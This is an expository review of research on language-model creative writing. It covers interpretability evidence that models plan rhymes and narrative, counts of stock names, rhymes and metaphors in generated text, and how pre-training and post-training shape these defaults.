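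The writing experiment is more informative. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama 900 prompts, half asking for a story and half for an explanation of the same topics, and had two other language models score the texts. Ablating the selected features lowered the agency score by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, the event sequence score by 1.40 and 1.20, and the world score by 1.27 and 1.03. Ablating the same number of random features lowered the scores by at most 0.44 in Gemma and 0.11 in Llama. Ablation also made more of the texts repetitive or nearly empty, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded those texts.

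When prompted for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a rider who swerved to avoid a car and hit a pothole. Without its agency features, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to explain the steps.

These features therefore help determine whether a model tells a story. They represent a kind of text rather than a particular plot, so removing them doesn't test whether Llama planned the pothole before writing that the rider set off.

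### Where the features don't match narrative theory

The three parts of the narrativity score come from the narratologist David Herman. To test whether the models represent narrative in the same three parts, Liu and colleagues assigned each feature to the part it correlated with most, then ablated each group of features separately. The table shows how each ablation changed Llama's scores when the prompt asked for a story.

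| Features ablated | Agency | Event sequence | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event sequence (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Ablating the agency features affected agency most, and ablating the event features affected event sequence most. But ablating the agency features affected event sequence more than ablating the event features did. Ablating the world features had no selective effect and lowered the world score far less than ablating the agency features did. The groups contain about the same number of features, so group size can't explain this. Gemma showed the same pattern.

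The scoring may be partly responsible. The judges' instructions describe a world as a place where characters can carry out a sequence of actions, so a text that loses its characters will probably lose points for its world too, even if it still describes a place.

The feature descriptions are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues used existing descriptions that a language model had written. Some fitted well, such as "significant chronological or sequential events" for a Gemma feature that correlated most with event sequence. But one of the Gemma features most closely tied to narrativity, with a correlation of 0.86, was described as "punctuation and sentence endings". Three Gemma features with nearly identical descriptions of punctuation ended up in three different groups.

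Sentence length might explain the punctuation features. Every passage in the collection is five sentences long, and sentences in a fairy tale tend to be shorter than those in a contract. A feature that is active at full stops would then have a higher average activation in the fairy tale, even if it has nothing to do with narrative.

The descriptions still contain some useful information, since classifiers given only a feature's description predicted its group with F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.58, compared with 0.33 for chance.

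### Story endings and science questions

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the features help models understand stories. In one test, the model reads four sentences and chooses the more sensible of two endings. In Gemma, ablating the narrative features lowered accuracy on the English stories by 9.1 percentage points more than random ablation did. In Llama, the difference was 6.4 points. Gemma also lost accuracy in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, although the researchers had selected the features using English passages. In Llama, the loss was clear only in English.

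As a control, the researchers used elementary science questions, which don't require following a story. On these questions, ablating the narrative features did little or no more harm than ablating random ones. Accuracy was 2.6 points higher than with random ablation in Gemma and 0.3 points lower in Llama.

However, the two tests differ in format as well as content. For the story endings, the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to two whole sentences. Ablation could affect this choice directly because it had already made the models worse at predicting narrative text. For the science questions, the models only had to pick a letter from A to D.

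A third test, CosmosQA, uses the same letter format but asks about causes and consequences in personal blog posts. Ablating the features lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in Gemma and 1.6 in Llama relative to random ablation, much less than on the story endings. The features may therefore matter more for predicting how a story is worded than for working out what happened in it.

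## Evidence from outputs that default rhymes, names and plots are statistical

Ablating a model's narrative features can stop it from telling a story, but it can't show why so many of its stories are about lighthouse keepers. Researchers have analysed more than a million poems and tens of thousands of stories to find out whether such defaults reflect the training data. They found strong defaults, some of which would not be expected from the pre-training text alone.

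### Elias, Mara and Elara

In 2024, Tian and colleagues found that generated stories were more uniformly positive and less emotionally intense than human-written ones, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026).

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, measured repetition in newer models. They collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7B OLMo model, using five bare prompts such as "Write a story". They extracted the characters' names, settings and professions, and found that at least one of the 11 most common words among these appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51%, "keeper" in 48%, "Elias" in 27%, "Mara" in 17% and "Elara" in 13%.

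Gemini used the name "Elias" most, GPT used "Mara" and OLMo used "Elara". Claude seldom used any of the three, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Bare prompts probably bring out defaults more strongly than the detailed requests many users make, although Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages, found that fixed lists of banned names only made models overuse other names. A method that drafts names, checks them and rejects overused ones reduced name concentration by 95%. But when the prompt gave the models nothing to build on, their stories still resembled one another, regardless of the characters' names.

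Plot details recur too. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for the opening of *Give It Up*, a very short story by Franz Kafka. A bakery served as a landmark in 16 of them.

### Stock rhymes

The largest count for poetry comes from *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), in which 16 open models generated 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Nineteen models wrote the 70,680 prompts, which reduced the risk that a single wording would make the poems alike.

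Two line-ending words counted as a rhyme pair if their sounds matched in a pronouncing dictionary and they were no more than two lines apart. Each model used 9,817 to 20,077 different pairs, so none lacked alternatives. Yet the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of a model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 human poems.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because each model wrote about 50 times as many poems as the human collection contains. A larger sample contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and tends to cover more of the total. The human poems were also published work on a different mix of topics.

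Some stock words are common to all the models, such as "light", which each used in more than 40% of its poems. Others are common in only one model family. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, but no other model used it in more than 2%. The general frequency of words in English does not easily explain a habit found in only one family.

Rhyme itself is also a default. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to write rhymed four-line stanzas even when the prompt called for something else. GPT-4 wrote five four-line stanzas when asked for a limerick, which usually has five lines.

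In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) tested nine models with 22 prompts and collected 15,018 poems. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, the models rhymed in 93% to 99% of their poems, a higher rate than poets reached in any period he examined. In his historical collections, between 84% and 91% of poems rhymed until the late nineteenth century, but only 4% of those by postwar poets did. When the prompt told the models not to rhyme or asked for an unrhymed form, they still rhymed 53% of the time on average, from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro.

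### Different models, similar answers

If a model's default choices were an accident of its own training, other models should have unrelated defaults. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for shared defaults by collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Their main results cover 25 models. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured their similarity, with identical answers scoring 1.

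When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may share training data or learn from text that other models wrote, but they couldn't check this for proprietary models.

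These scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues use random pairs of answers, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference. But answers to different requests have different subjects, so they would score low however original the models were. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the original score reflects the shared subject.

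Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time and used another model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 90.2% of the answers in the original researchers' data from 43 other models. The river is an extreme example, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and "time is a river" is a cliché in human writing too, so it's unclear how much more often models use it than people do.

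### Looking for the source in the training text

The simplest statistical explanation is that models most often write what appears most often in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno tested this on OLMo, whose training data is public, and also counted the words in 2,700 contemporary novels. The table shows how often each of four words occurs per million words of text.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo's pre-training text | Fiction in OLMo's post-training data | OLMo's own stories |
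|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

In the pre-training fiction, "Mara" is the most common of the three names and "Elara" the least common, but OLMo's stories reverse that order. The post-training data has the names in the same order as the stories, but with a smaller gap between them. "Elara" is about twice as common as "Elias" in the post-training fiction and seven times as common in OLMo's stories.

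With only three names, the matching order could be a coincidence. Post-training frequency also doesn't fully explain how often OLMo uses a word. "Lighthouse" is less common than "Mara" in the post-training fiction but 23 times as common in OLMo's stories. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words.

In OLMo's post-training data, the 11 words appear in 3.0% of the stories the model learned to imitate, 8.0% of the preferred answers in the preference data, and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small set of examples can have a disproportionate effect when the training method is powerful. They didn't retrain OLMo without those examples, so their evidence is correlational.

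They also suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction or contains sexual material, so a model that avoids both would have fewer stories to draw on. Lighthouse stories could be common among the rest, even though they are rare overall. They could also be common among replies to bare requests like "Write a story". Word counts over all fiction wouldn't reveal either pattern.

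Plots and narrative styles are harder to count than names. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) took a step towards measuring style in the training text. They trained classifiers to score passages on features such as conflict, sensory detail and how far the reader sees events through a character's eyes, then applied the classifiers to about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open collection of pre-training text.

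The features varied by source. Passages from Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, scored high on conflict and on characters' perspectives, but lower on how firmly they placed events in time. Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern. Adding more Reddit posts to the training text would therefore change the kind of narrative it contains as well as the amount.

Passages also varied widely within each source. Passages of creative writing differed from one another about as much as passages in the whole collection did, so a model trained on Dolma is trained on more than one kind of story. Johnson and colleagues don't show that any of these features affects what a model writes. To find out, researchers would have to train models on different mixtures of text and compare their stories.

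The cause of the models' rhyme habit is also unclear. In *TrochAIc*, Glaser (2025) attributes their 1890s-sounding verse to a combination of digitisation, copyright, literary history and the choice of training tasks. If copyright kept modern poems out of the training text, the poems in it should rhyme more than those left out. Heuser tested this by searching Dolma for lines from known poems and checking whether closed models could recite them. The poems he found rhymed no more often than the ones he didn't.

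This counts against a simple selection effect, but his comparison covered poems from established collections, and the web also contains a lot of amateur verse and song lyrics. A modest majority of rhymed poems in the training text would also be enough for a model to rhyme 95% of the time if a later stage of training exaggerated the tendency to rhyme.

### How raters' taste can sharpen a default

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe how that could happen. In a common form of post-training, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The paper proposes that people tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. It therefore writes the reward as

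reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

The base probability is how likely the answer was before post-training, and serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The number α measures how strongly raters favour typical text, and zero would mean they don't. The full formula also includes a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the result.

Training increases the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, a standard result gives the best possible outcome:

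new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Substituting the first formula into the second turns the logarithm back into a probability, raised to a power:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Suppose a model has written a line ending in "light", and three equally good next lines end in "night", "bright" and "kite". Before post-training, their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3, so post-training cubes each probability, giving 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing by their sum, 0.160, gives new probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%, so "night" becomes more common even though no rater thought it was a better rhyme.

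Sharpening never changes which of several equally good answers is more likely. It could turn a tendency to rhyme into a near-certainty, but it couldn't by itself move "Elara" from behind "Mara" to far ahead. An earlier training stage, in which the model imitates example answers, could have put "Elara" ahead first. That would fit the OLMo figures, but nobody has tested it.

The formula also leaves open whether the model plans "night" or improvises it, since both routes could give the same probabilities.

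*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

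This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence that this preference is a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable. The raters were also judging helpfulness, not the quality of poems.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent α would be a hundred times smaller. This doesn't change the direction of the effect, but its size in a long story is uncertain.

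### The same model before and after post-training

If post-training sharpens a model's defaults, the model should write more varied text before this training than after it. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a 32B OLMo model: the base model and the model after each of three post-training stages. The first stage trained the model to imitate example answers, the second trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the third used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

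Each version continued human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, from several points in each story. The researchers compared the continuations with what the human authors wrote next. They measured how unevenly the text moved between topics, labelled the emotion in each sentence, and calculated how much the style varied from story to story. The table gives the *New Yorker* results.

| Measure | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
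|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human writers, and its style varied far more. Post-training moved both measures below the human level. The muted tone of the post-trained model's stories therefore can't be a simple copy of the pre-training text, because the base model was trained on that text and differed from human writers in the opposite direction.

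Most of the fall in style variation came in the first stage, when it dropped from 6.03 to 0.84. The change of prompt may account for some of this drop, because the base model received only the unfinished story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. That instruction was the same for all the later versions, and variation still fell to 0.49 in the second stage, then changed little in the third.

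The second stage's effect is clearer on a different measure. The researchers had each version continue the same opening five times and measured how much the style varied. The variation was 0.83 times the base model's after the first stage and about 0.4 times after both the second and the third. The typicality account predicts a large drop at the second stage, because that stage trains on preferences. But Li and colleagues didn't examine the preference data, so they can't say whether a preference for typical text caused the drop.

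The researchers also compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In all three, post-training reduced the share of emotionally intense sentences and made topic changes more even. Its effect on style was less consistent. For poetry, Heuser compared two versions of Llama 3.1 and named instruction tuning as one cause of the models' preference for regular, traditional verse.

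Even after post-training, models can still write less typical poems and stories, but they seldom do so when asked for just one. *Verbalized Sampling* tested a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each. Averaged over the models tested, this raised the diversity score from 11.4 to 21.9 out of 100 for poems and from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories. Most of the gain came from asking for several answers at once, since a request for a list without probabilities scored 18.3 for poems and 29.6 for stories.

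## Whether internal plans count against the statistical account

The rhyme experiments investigated when a model represents a word it will write later, while the counts of Elaras and lighthouses show which words models favour. A model could plan every rhyme and still choose the same few each time, so evidence of planning does not automatically count against a statistical explanation of defaults. This evidence bears directly on the claim that a model picks each token without representing what comes later, but much less directly on the claim that the model's choices reflect its training text and the scoring used in post-training.

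### Two routes to the same lines

Suppose a model completes the carrot couplet by making two choices. It first picks the rhyme, "rabbit" with probability 0.7 or "habit" with probability 0.3. It then picks an opening to suit the rhyme. For "rabbit", it opens with "was like a" 80% of the time and "was a" the other 20%. For "habit", it uses "was like a" only 10% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives the frequency of each kind of line:

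| Opening | Ends in "rabbit" | Ends in "habit" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was like a" | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.59 |
| "was a" | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

Now suppose another model improvises. It picks the opening first, "was like a" with probability 0.59 or "was a" with 0.41. After "was like a", it ends on "rabbit" with probability 0.56 ÷ 0.59 = 0.949. After "was a", it does so with probability 0.14 ÷ 0.41 = 0.341. Since 0.59 × 0.949 = 0.56 and 0.41 × 0.341 = 0.14, it writes every kind of line exactly as often as the planning model does. The same holds for any probabilities, because

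P(rhyme) × P(opening, given the rhyme) = P(opening) × P(rhyme, given the opening)

The model that plans and the one that doesn't both end 70% of their lines on "rabbit", so planning hasn't changed how strongly the model favors that word. A researcher couldn't tell from the word counts which model planned, even with a million couplets from each.

Post-training might not distinguish the two models either. Suppose raters prefer typical text, and training therefore cubes the probability of each kind of line and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of "rabbit" would then rise from 70% to over 90% in both models.

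An intervention could distinguish the planning model from the improvising one. If the researcher suppresses "rabbit" before the line begins, the planning model has only "habit" left as a rhyme, and the share of its lines that open with "was like a" falls from 59% to 10%. The improvising model has no representation of "rabbit" to suppress at that point, so it still opens 59% of its lines that way. Haiku behaved like the planning model when it dropped "like a starving" and wrote "a powerful habit".

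The example simplifies how a real model works. A language model's newline state is the same every time it reads the same first line, and chance enters only when it samples a token. The 0.7 and 0.3 are therefore better understood as the strengths of two candidates that the model represents at once, as Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit". Both candidates can influence the opening, and the opening the model samples can then favour one of them, so a single line can involve both planning and improvisation.

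Planning could still change a default in practice, because a model that can prepare for an awkward rhyme might use words that an improvising model could rarely fit into a line. The example shows only that planning doesn't always change the default.

### When a later word shapes an earlier one

The best evidence against the claim about process is that a word Haiku had not yet written affected the words before it. The injection experiments are further evidence against it. In one poem Lindsey and colleagues tested, the first line introduced a bot named Claude, and without injection Haiku ended the second line in "flawed". When the researchers injected "green", Haiku wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". That line is hard to explain as a common phrase retrieved from the training text.

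A defender of the statistical account can correctly say that Haiku was still predicting the next token, and that the "rabbit" features were one more influence on the probability of "like". But every language model of this kind outputs next-token probabilities by design, so no discovery about its hidden states could count against that claim. The account's claim about process is worth testing only if it denies that the model represents later words, and that version is false for Haiku's carrot couplet.

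The defender has a better reply, which is that the evidence for planning is limited in scope. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and the larger Qwen models mostly carry forward a sound, which an improvising model would also need. Jacopin found that interventions at the newline in Gemma 2 2B had no clear effect on the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in every model they tested, but the signs were weaker in smaller models. The claim about process could therefore still be true of many lines, and perhaps of some small models, but not of language models in general.

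The choice between "a" and "an" seems to count against the claim about source as well. A model that only followed overall word frequency would always write "a". Planning features matter most when a model has to write the less common "an", so they seem to help it avoid defaulting to "a". When "an" was correct, Hanna and Ameisen found that more of the influence on the output passed through planning features when a model answered correctly than when it didn't. When "a" was correct, the difference was smaller and went the other way. The 4B and 8B models also had far fewer planning features active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded.

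But overall word frequency is a crude version of the statistical account. After a description of someone who handles financial records, "an accountant" is probably more common than "a" and some other noun, so the planning features help the model match its training text more closely. The result therefore counts against an explanation based on the frequency of single words, but fits one that takes context into account.

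If that defence lets "context" include anything a model might learn to represent, even words it has not written yet, the statistical account is compatible with every possible result. To keep the account testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which contexts matter and which words should be common in them.

### Plans that lead to stock rhymes

A model may also reach its defaults by planning. "Rabbit" and "habit" are among the first rhymes many people would think of for "grab it". When Lindsey and colleagues did not intervene, Haiku followed a line ending in "light" with one ending in "night", and a line ending in "delight" with one ending in "might". The researchers don't show that Haiku planned these endings, but if it did, the plans led to ordinary rhymes.

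None of the rhyme studies compared how conventional planned and improvised words were. Lindsey and colleagues' poems could be used for a first comparison, since the researchers found features for planned words in some poems but not in others. If rhymes were equally common in both groups, planning would probably have little to do with Haiku's defaults. The comparison would be imperfect, because a transcoder is more likely to have features for common words and could miss plans for rare ones.

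The uneven development of planning also fits the statistical account. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models first learn the kinds of planning that most reduce their training error. If so, models learn to plan because it improves their predictions, just as they learn any other regularity in the text. The separate circuits they found for different tasks fit this view better than a single general ability to plan would.

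Opponents of the statistical account reply that a mechanism can come from training and still do more than reproduce frequencies. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature is active on simple sums, and also when Haiku predicts the end time of a measurement in an astronomical table or the year in a journal citation. Haiku learned to add from text, but it can use the same step where nobody has written out a sum. The planning mechanism also seems to be reusable, since it could use a "green" feature taken from another poem.

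This reply is convincing about the mechanism, but the claim about source is mostly about which words the model chooses. Even if Haiku has a general ability to write towards a chosen word, it may choose "night" because "night" so often follows "light" in its training text.

### Did rhyme features come from web verse?

In his April 2026 paper, Jacopin suggests that even the features for rhyme come from training on poetry published on the web. He gives two reasons. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time when he first showed it a couplet with a different rhyme. The rate rose to 81% when he put the target words inside HTML tags for strong emphasis. Jacopin calls this direct evidence that the model learned from poetry on web pages.

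An increase of three percentage points only weakly supports that conclusion. Web pages of all kinds use emphasis tags, and the tags might just have made the model attend more to the words inside them. A better test would compare the tags with other ways of marking a word, such as capital letters or asterisks.

His other reason comes from his search for features that promote single words. In a Gemma transcoder with about 426,000 features, he found 287 of them, which he sorted into 35 rhyme groups. He then searched a larger transcoder, with 2.5 million features, for features specific to computer code or cooking. He found 1,883 candidates for code and 628 for cooking, but all were false positives. Jacopin concludes that transcoders of this size have separate features only for common subjects with distinctive sounds, such as the rhymes in web poetry.

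However, a pronouncing dictionary can sort almost any list of common words into rhyme groups. A feature that promotes "about" might have developed from news reports or recipes, and grouping it with one for "shout" doesn't show that the model learned either word from verse. The search also favoured rhyme because it matched features to individual words, which can identify a rhyme but usually not a type of program or a style of cooking.

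The suggestion is still plausible, since a model has to learn somewhere which words rhyme, and the web contains a lot of verse. To test it, researchers could train two small models on the same text, except with verse and song lyrics removed for one of them, and compare the features that develop. Even a clear result would mainly explain how a model learns to rhyme, and might explain little about why it prefers some rhymes to others.

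### Looking for a default inside a model

No published study seems to have found a stock rhyme, name or ending in a model's hidden states and shown that planning it early causes the model to default to it. Some recent work has looked for the source of repetitive writing in a model's weights or early training, which comes closer to such evidence than counting outputs does.

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, investigated which layers are responsible for the variety that post-training removes. In post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they restored a block of consecutive layers to the weights it had before post-training. They chose the block by testing requests with a known set of valid answers, such as asking for a random whole number from 0 to 5. They picked the block that, when restored, gave the most varied answers while keeping at least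 90% of the probability that the post-trained model assigned to valid answers.

The best blocks were in the middle of the networks, or extended from the middle towards the end. Restoring them made poems, stories and jokes 42.5% more diverse on average and lowered their quality scores by 2.1%. Averaging the old and new weights across every layer increased diversity less (27.3%) and lowered quality more (6.0%).

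The researchers tested whether the position of the block mattered by asking open-ended factual questions, such as requests to name a national park. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network made little difference, and restoring layers at the end could make the answers less accurate. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which followed 13 models through post-training, also traces the loss of diversity to the weights rather than to writing out reasoning before an answer.

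These results link lost variety to particular parts of a network, but not to plans. The diversity score for creative writing is based on how similar the texts are overall, so it doesn't show whether the restored models used fewer stock rhymes or lighthouses. The researchers also didn't look for representations of later words.

There is an interesting overlap with the rhyme experiments. In Gemma-2-9B, the restored block covers layers 17 to 27. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes in the post-trained version of the same model by steering its newline state in layer 27. This may be a coincidence, especially as the layer-restoration study chose its block using random digits and letters. But it suggests a direct test of the link between plans and defaults:

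1. Restore the middle layers and record the newline state after a line ending in "light".
2. Copy only that state into the ordinary post-trained model, then let it write the next line.
3. Repeat with many first lines and count how often the model uses stock rhymes such as "night".

If the rhymes became more varied and the words leading up to them also changed, part of the default would be stored in the newline state. If not, post-training might have narrowed the choice later in the line.

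### Favourites that exist before post-training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested where a model's default images come from by controlling its post-training data. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instruction-and-answer examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics or images they planned to test. The trained model still favoured one image for most topics, such as a river for time.

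In separate training runs, the researchers added one metaphor for each test topic. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share was only 1% to 12%. Food images had no effect. After training on an example that called time a sandwich, the model never used that image, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river. The model adopted an implausible image for time only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

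The favourite metaphors could also appear without post-training. When completing a plain sentence, the base model compared time to various things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's answer might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, the base version of OLMo 3 called time a thief in 85% of cases.

Fortier and her co-authors conclude that post-training reveals and amplifies preferences from pre-training but doesn't introduce new ones. This is too strong as a general rule, because enough copies of the sandwich-like examples did introduce a new image. "Elara" may have been introduced in the same way. It is rare in OLMo's pre-training fiction, but the post-training data included thousands of stories with stock words. The two studies used different versions of OLMo and different tasks, so this is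 only a possible way to reconcile them.

The metaphor study also reports, from a preliminary analysis, that how often an image appears in the pre-training text doesn't by itself predict which image a model will favour. This would count against the simplest version of the claim about source, but the researchers say they did not directly analyse any pre-training text. They also didn't examine hidden states, so the study doesn't show whether the model represents "river" before writing "time is a" or chooses it only afterwards.

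### Could a narrow style make planning easier?

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that a model needs to be able to predict its own later text to write a long, coherent answer, and that post-training makes this easier by narrowing what it writes. On this account, a default is useful because it gives the rest of the text a fixed point to lead to.

Researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from older models such as Llama 2. After post-training with human feedback, the models often repeated whole phrases in the same order across answers to the same prompt. The most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the answers on average. The researchers call these repeated phrases anchor spans and compare them to an outline. Base models had no such structure, even when the sampling was adjusted so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases.

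They also trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B to predict one to three tokens beyond the next one. The probes did better on the post-trained model's own text than on the base model's. This could mean the post-trained model plans further ahead, but the researchers acknowledge that its text is also more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. They didn't change any hidden states to test whether the anchor spans depended on an early representation.

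Comparing more models wouldn't settle the question, because planning and repetition may increase together for unrelated reasons. Maar and colleagues found that larger and instruction-tuned models score higher on planning. According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger models also write less varied text than smaller ones after post-training, perhaps because they fit the narrow post-training examples more closely. Planning and stock phrases should therefore be correlated even if neither causes the other. No one has tested whether a plan ever produces a creative default.

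### The same problem in stories

The claim about process is stronger for stories, because there is little evidence that a model represents a distant event and uses it to shape the text leading up to it. Probes can predict broad types of event, but in most cases no better than predictors that see only the text.

The claim about source is better supported, at least for names, although how common a name is doesn't fully explain its use. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* compared the five most common names in generated stories with the five most popular in birth registers. The lists had no names in common in three of the four languages, and in French they shared only Leo, which accounted for 16.6% of the characters but 0.7% of births. Hamilton and Mimno also checked amateur stories from Reddit, where their stock words were about as rare as in published novels.

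Whatever the source, counts can't show how the model reaches the name. One Gemini story in Hamilton and Mimno's collection opens with a lighthouse and then introduces Elias, who has kept it for forty years. The model may have represented Elias the keeper before it began writing and chosen the lighthouse to suit him. Or it may have written "lighthouse" first, which made a keeper likely, and then given the keeper the usual name. As with "rabbit" and "was like a", either route could produce the same stories equally often.

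The prompt "Write a story" always gives a particular model the same hidden states, yet only some of its stories contain a character named Elias. Those states therefore can't determine whether he appears, although they could make him likely. The first few words the model samples may also strongly affect whether he does.

Some of the planning may also happen in the text the model writes. Claude titled more than half of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", and a model that has already written that title needs no hidden plan to put a lighthouse in the story. The study used a version of OLMo that reasons in writing before it answers, so it could have chosen a character in that reasoning. To find a hidden plan, researchers would have to examine the model's hidden states before it writes a title or any reasoning.

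Researchers could, for example, suppress features for "Elias" at the end of the prompt and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If Elias were part of a plan that shaped the setting, lighthouses should become less common, just as the comparison disappeared when researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku. If the model chose the name only when it reached that point in the story, the lighthouse should remain, and the character would probably still be called Elias.
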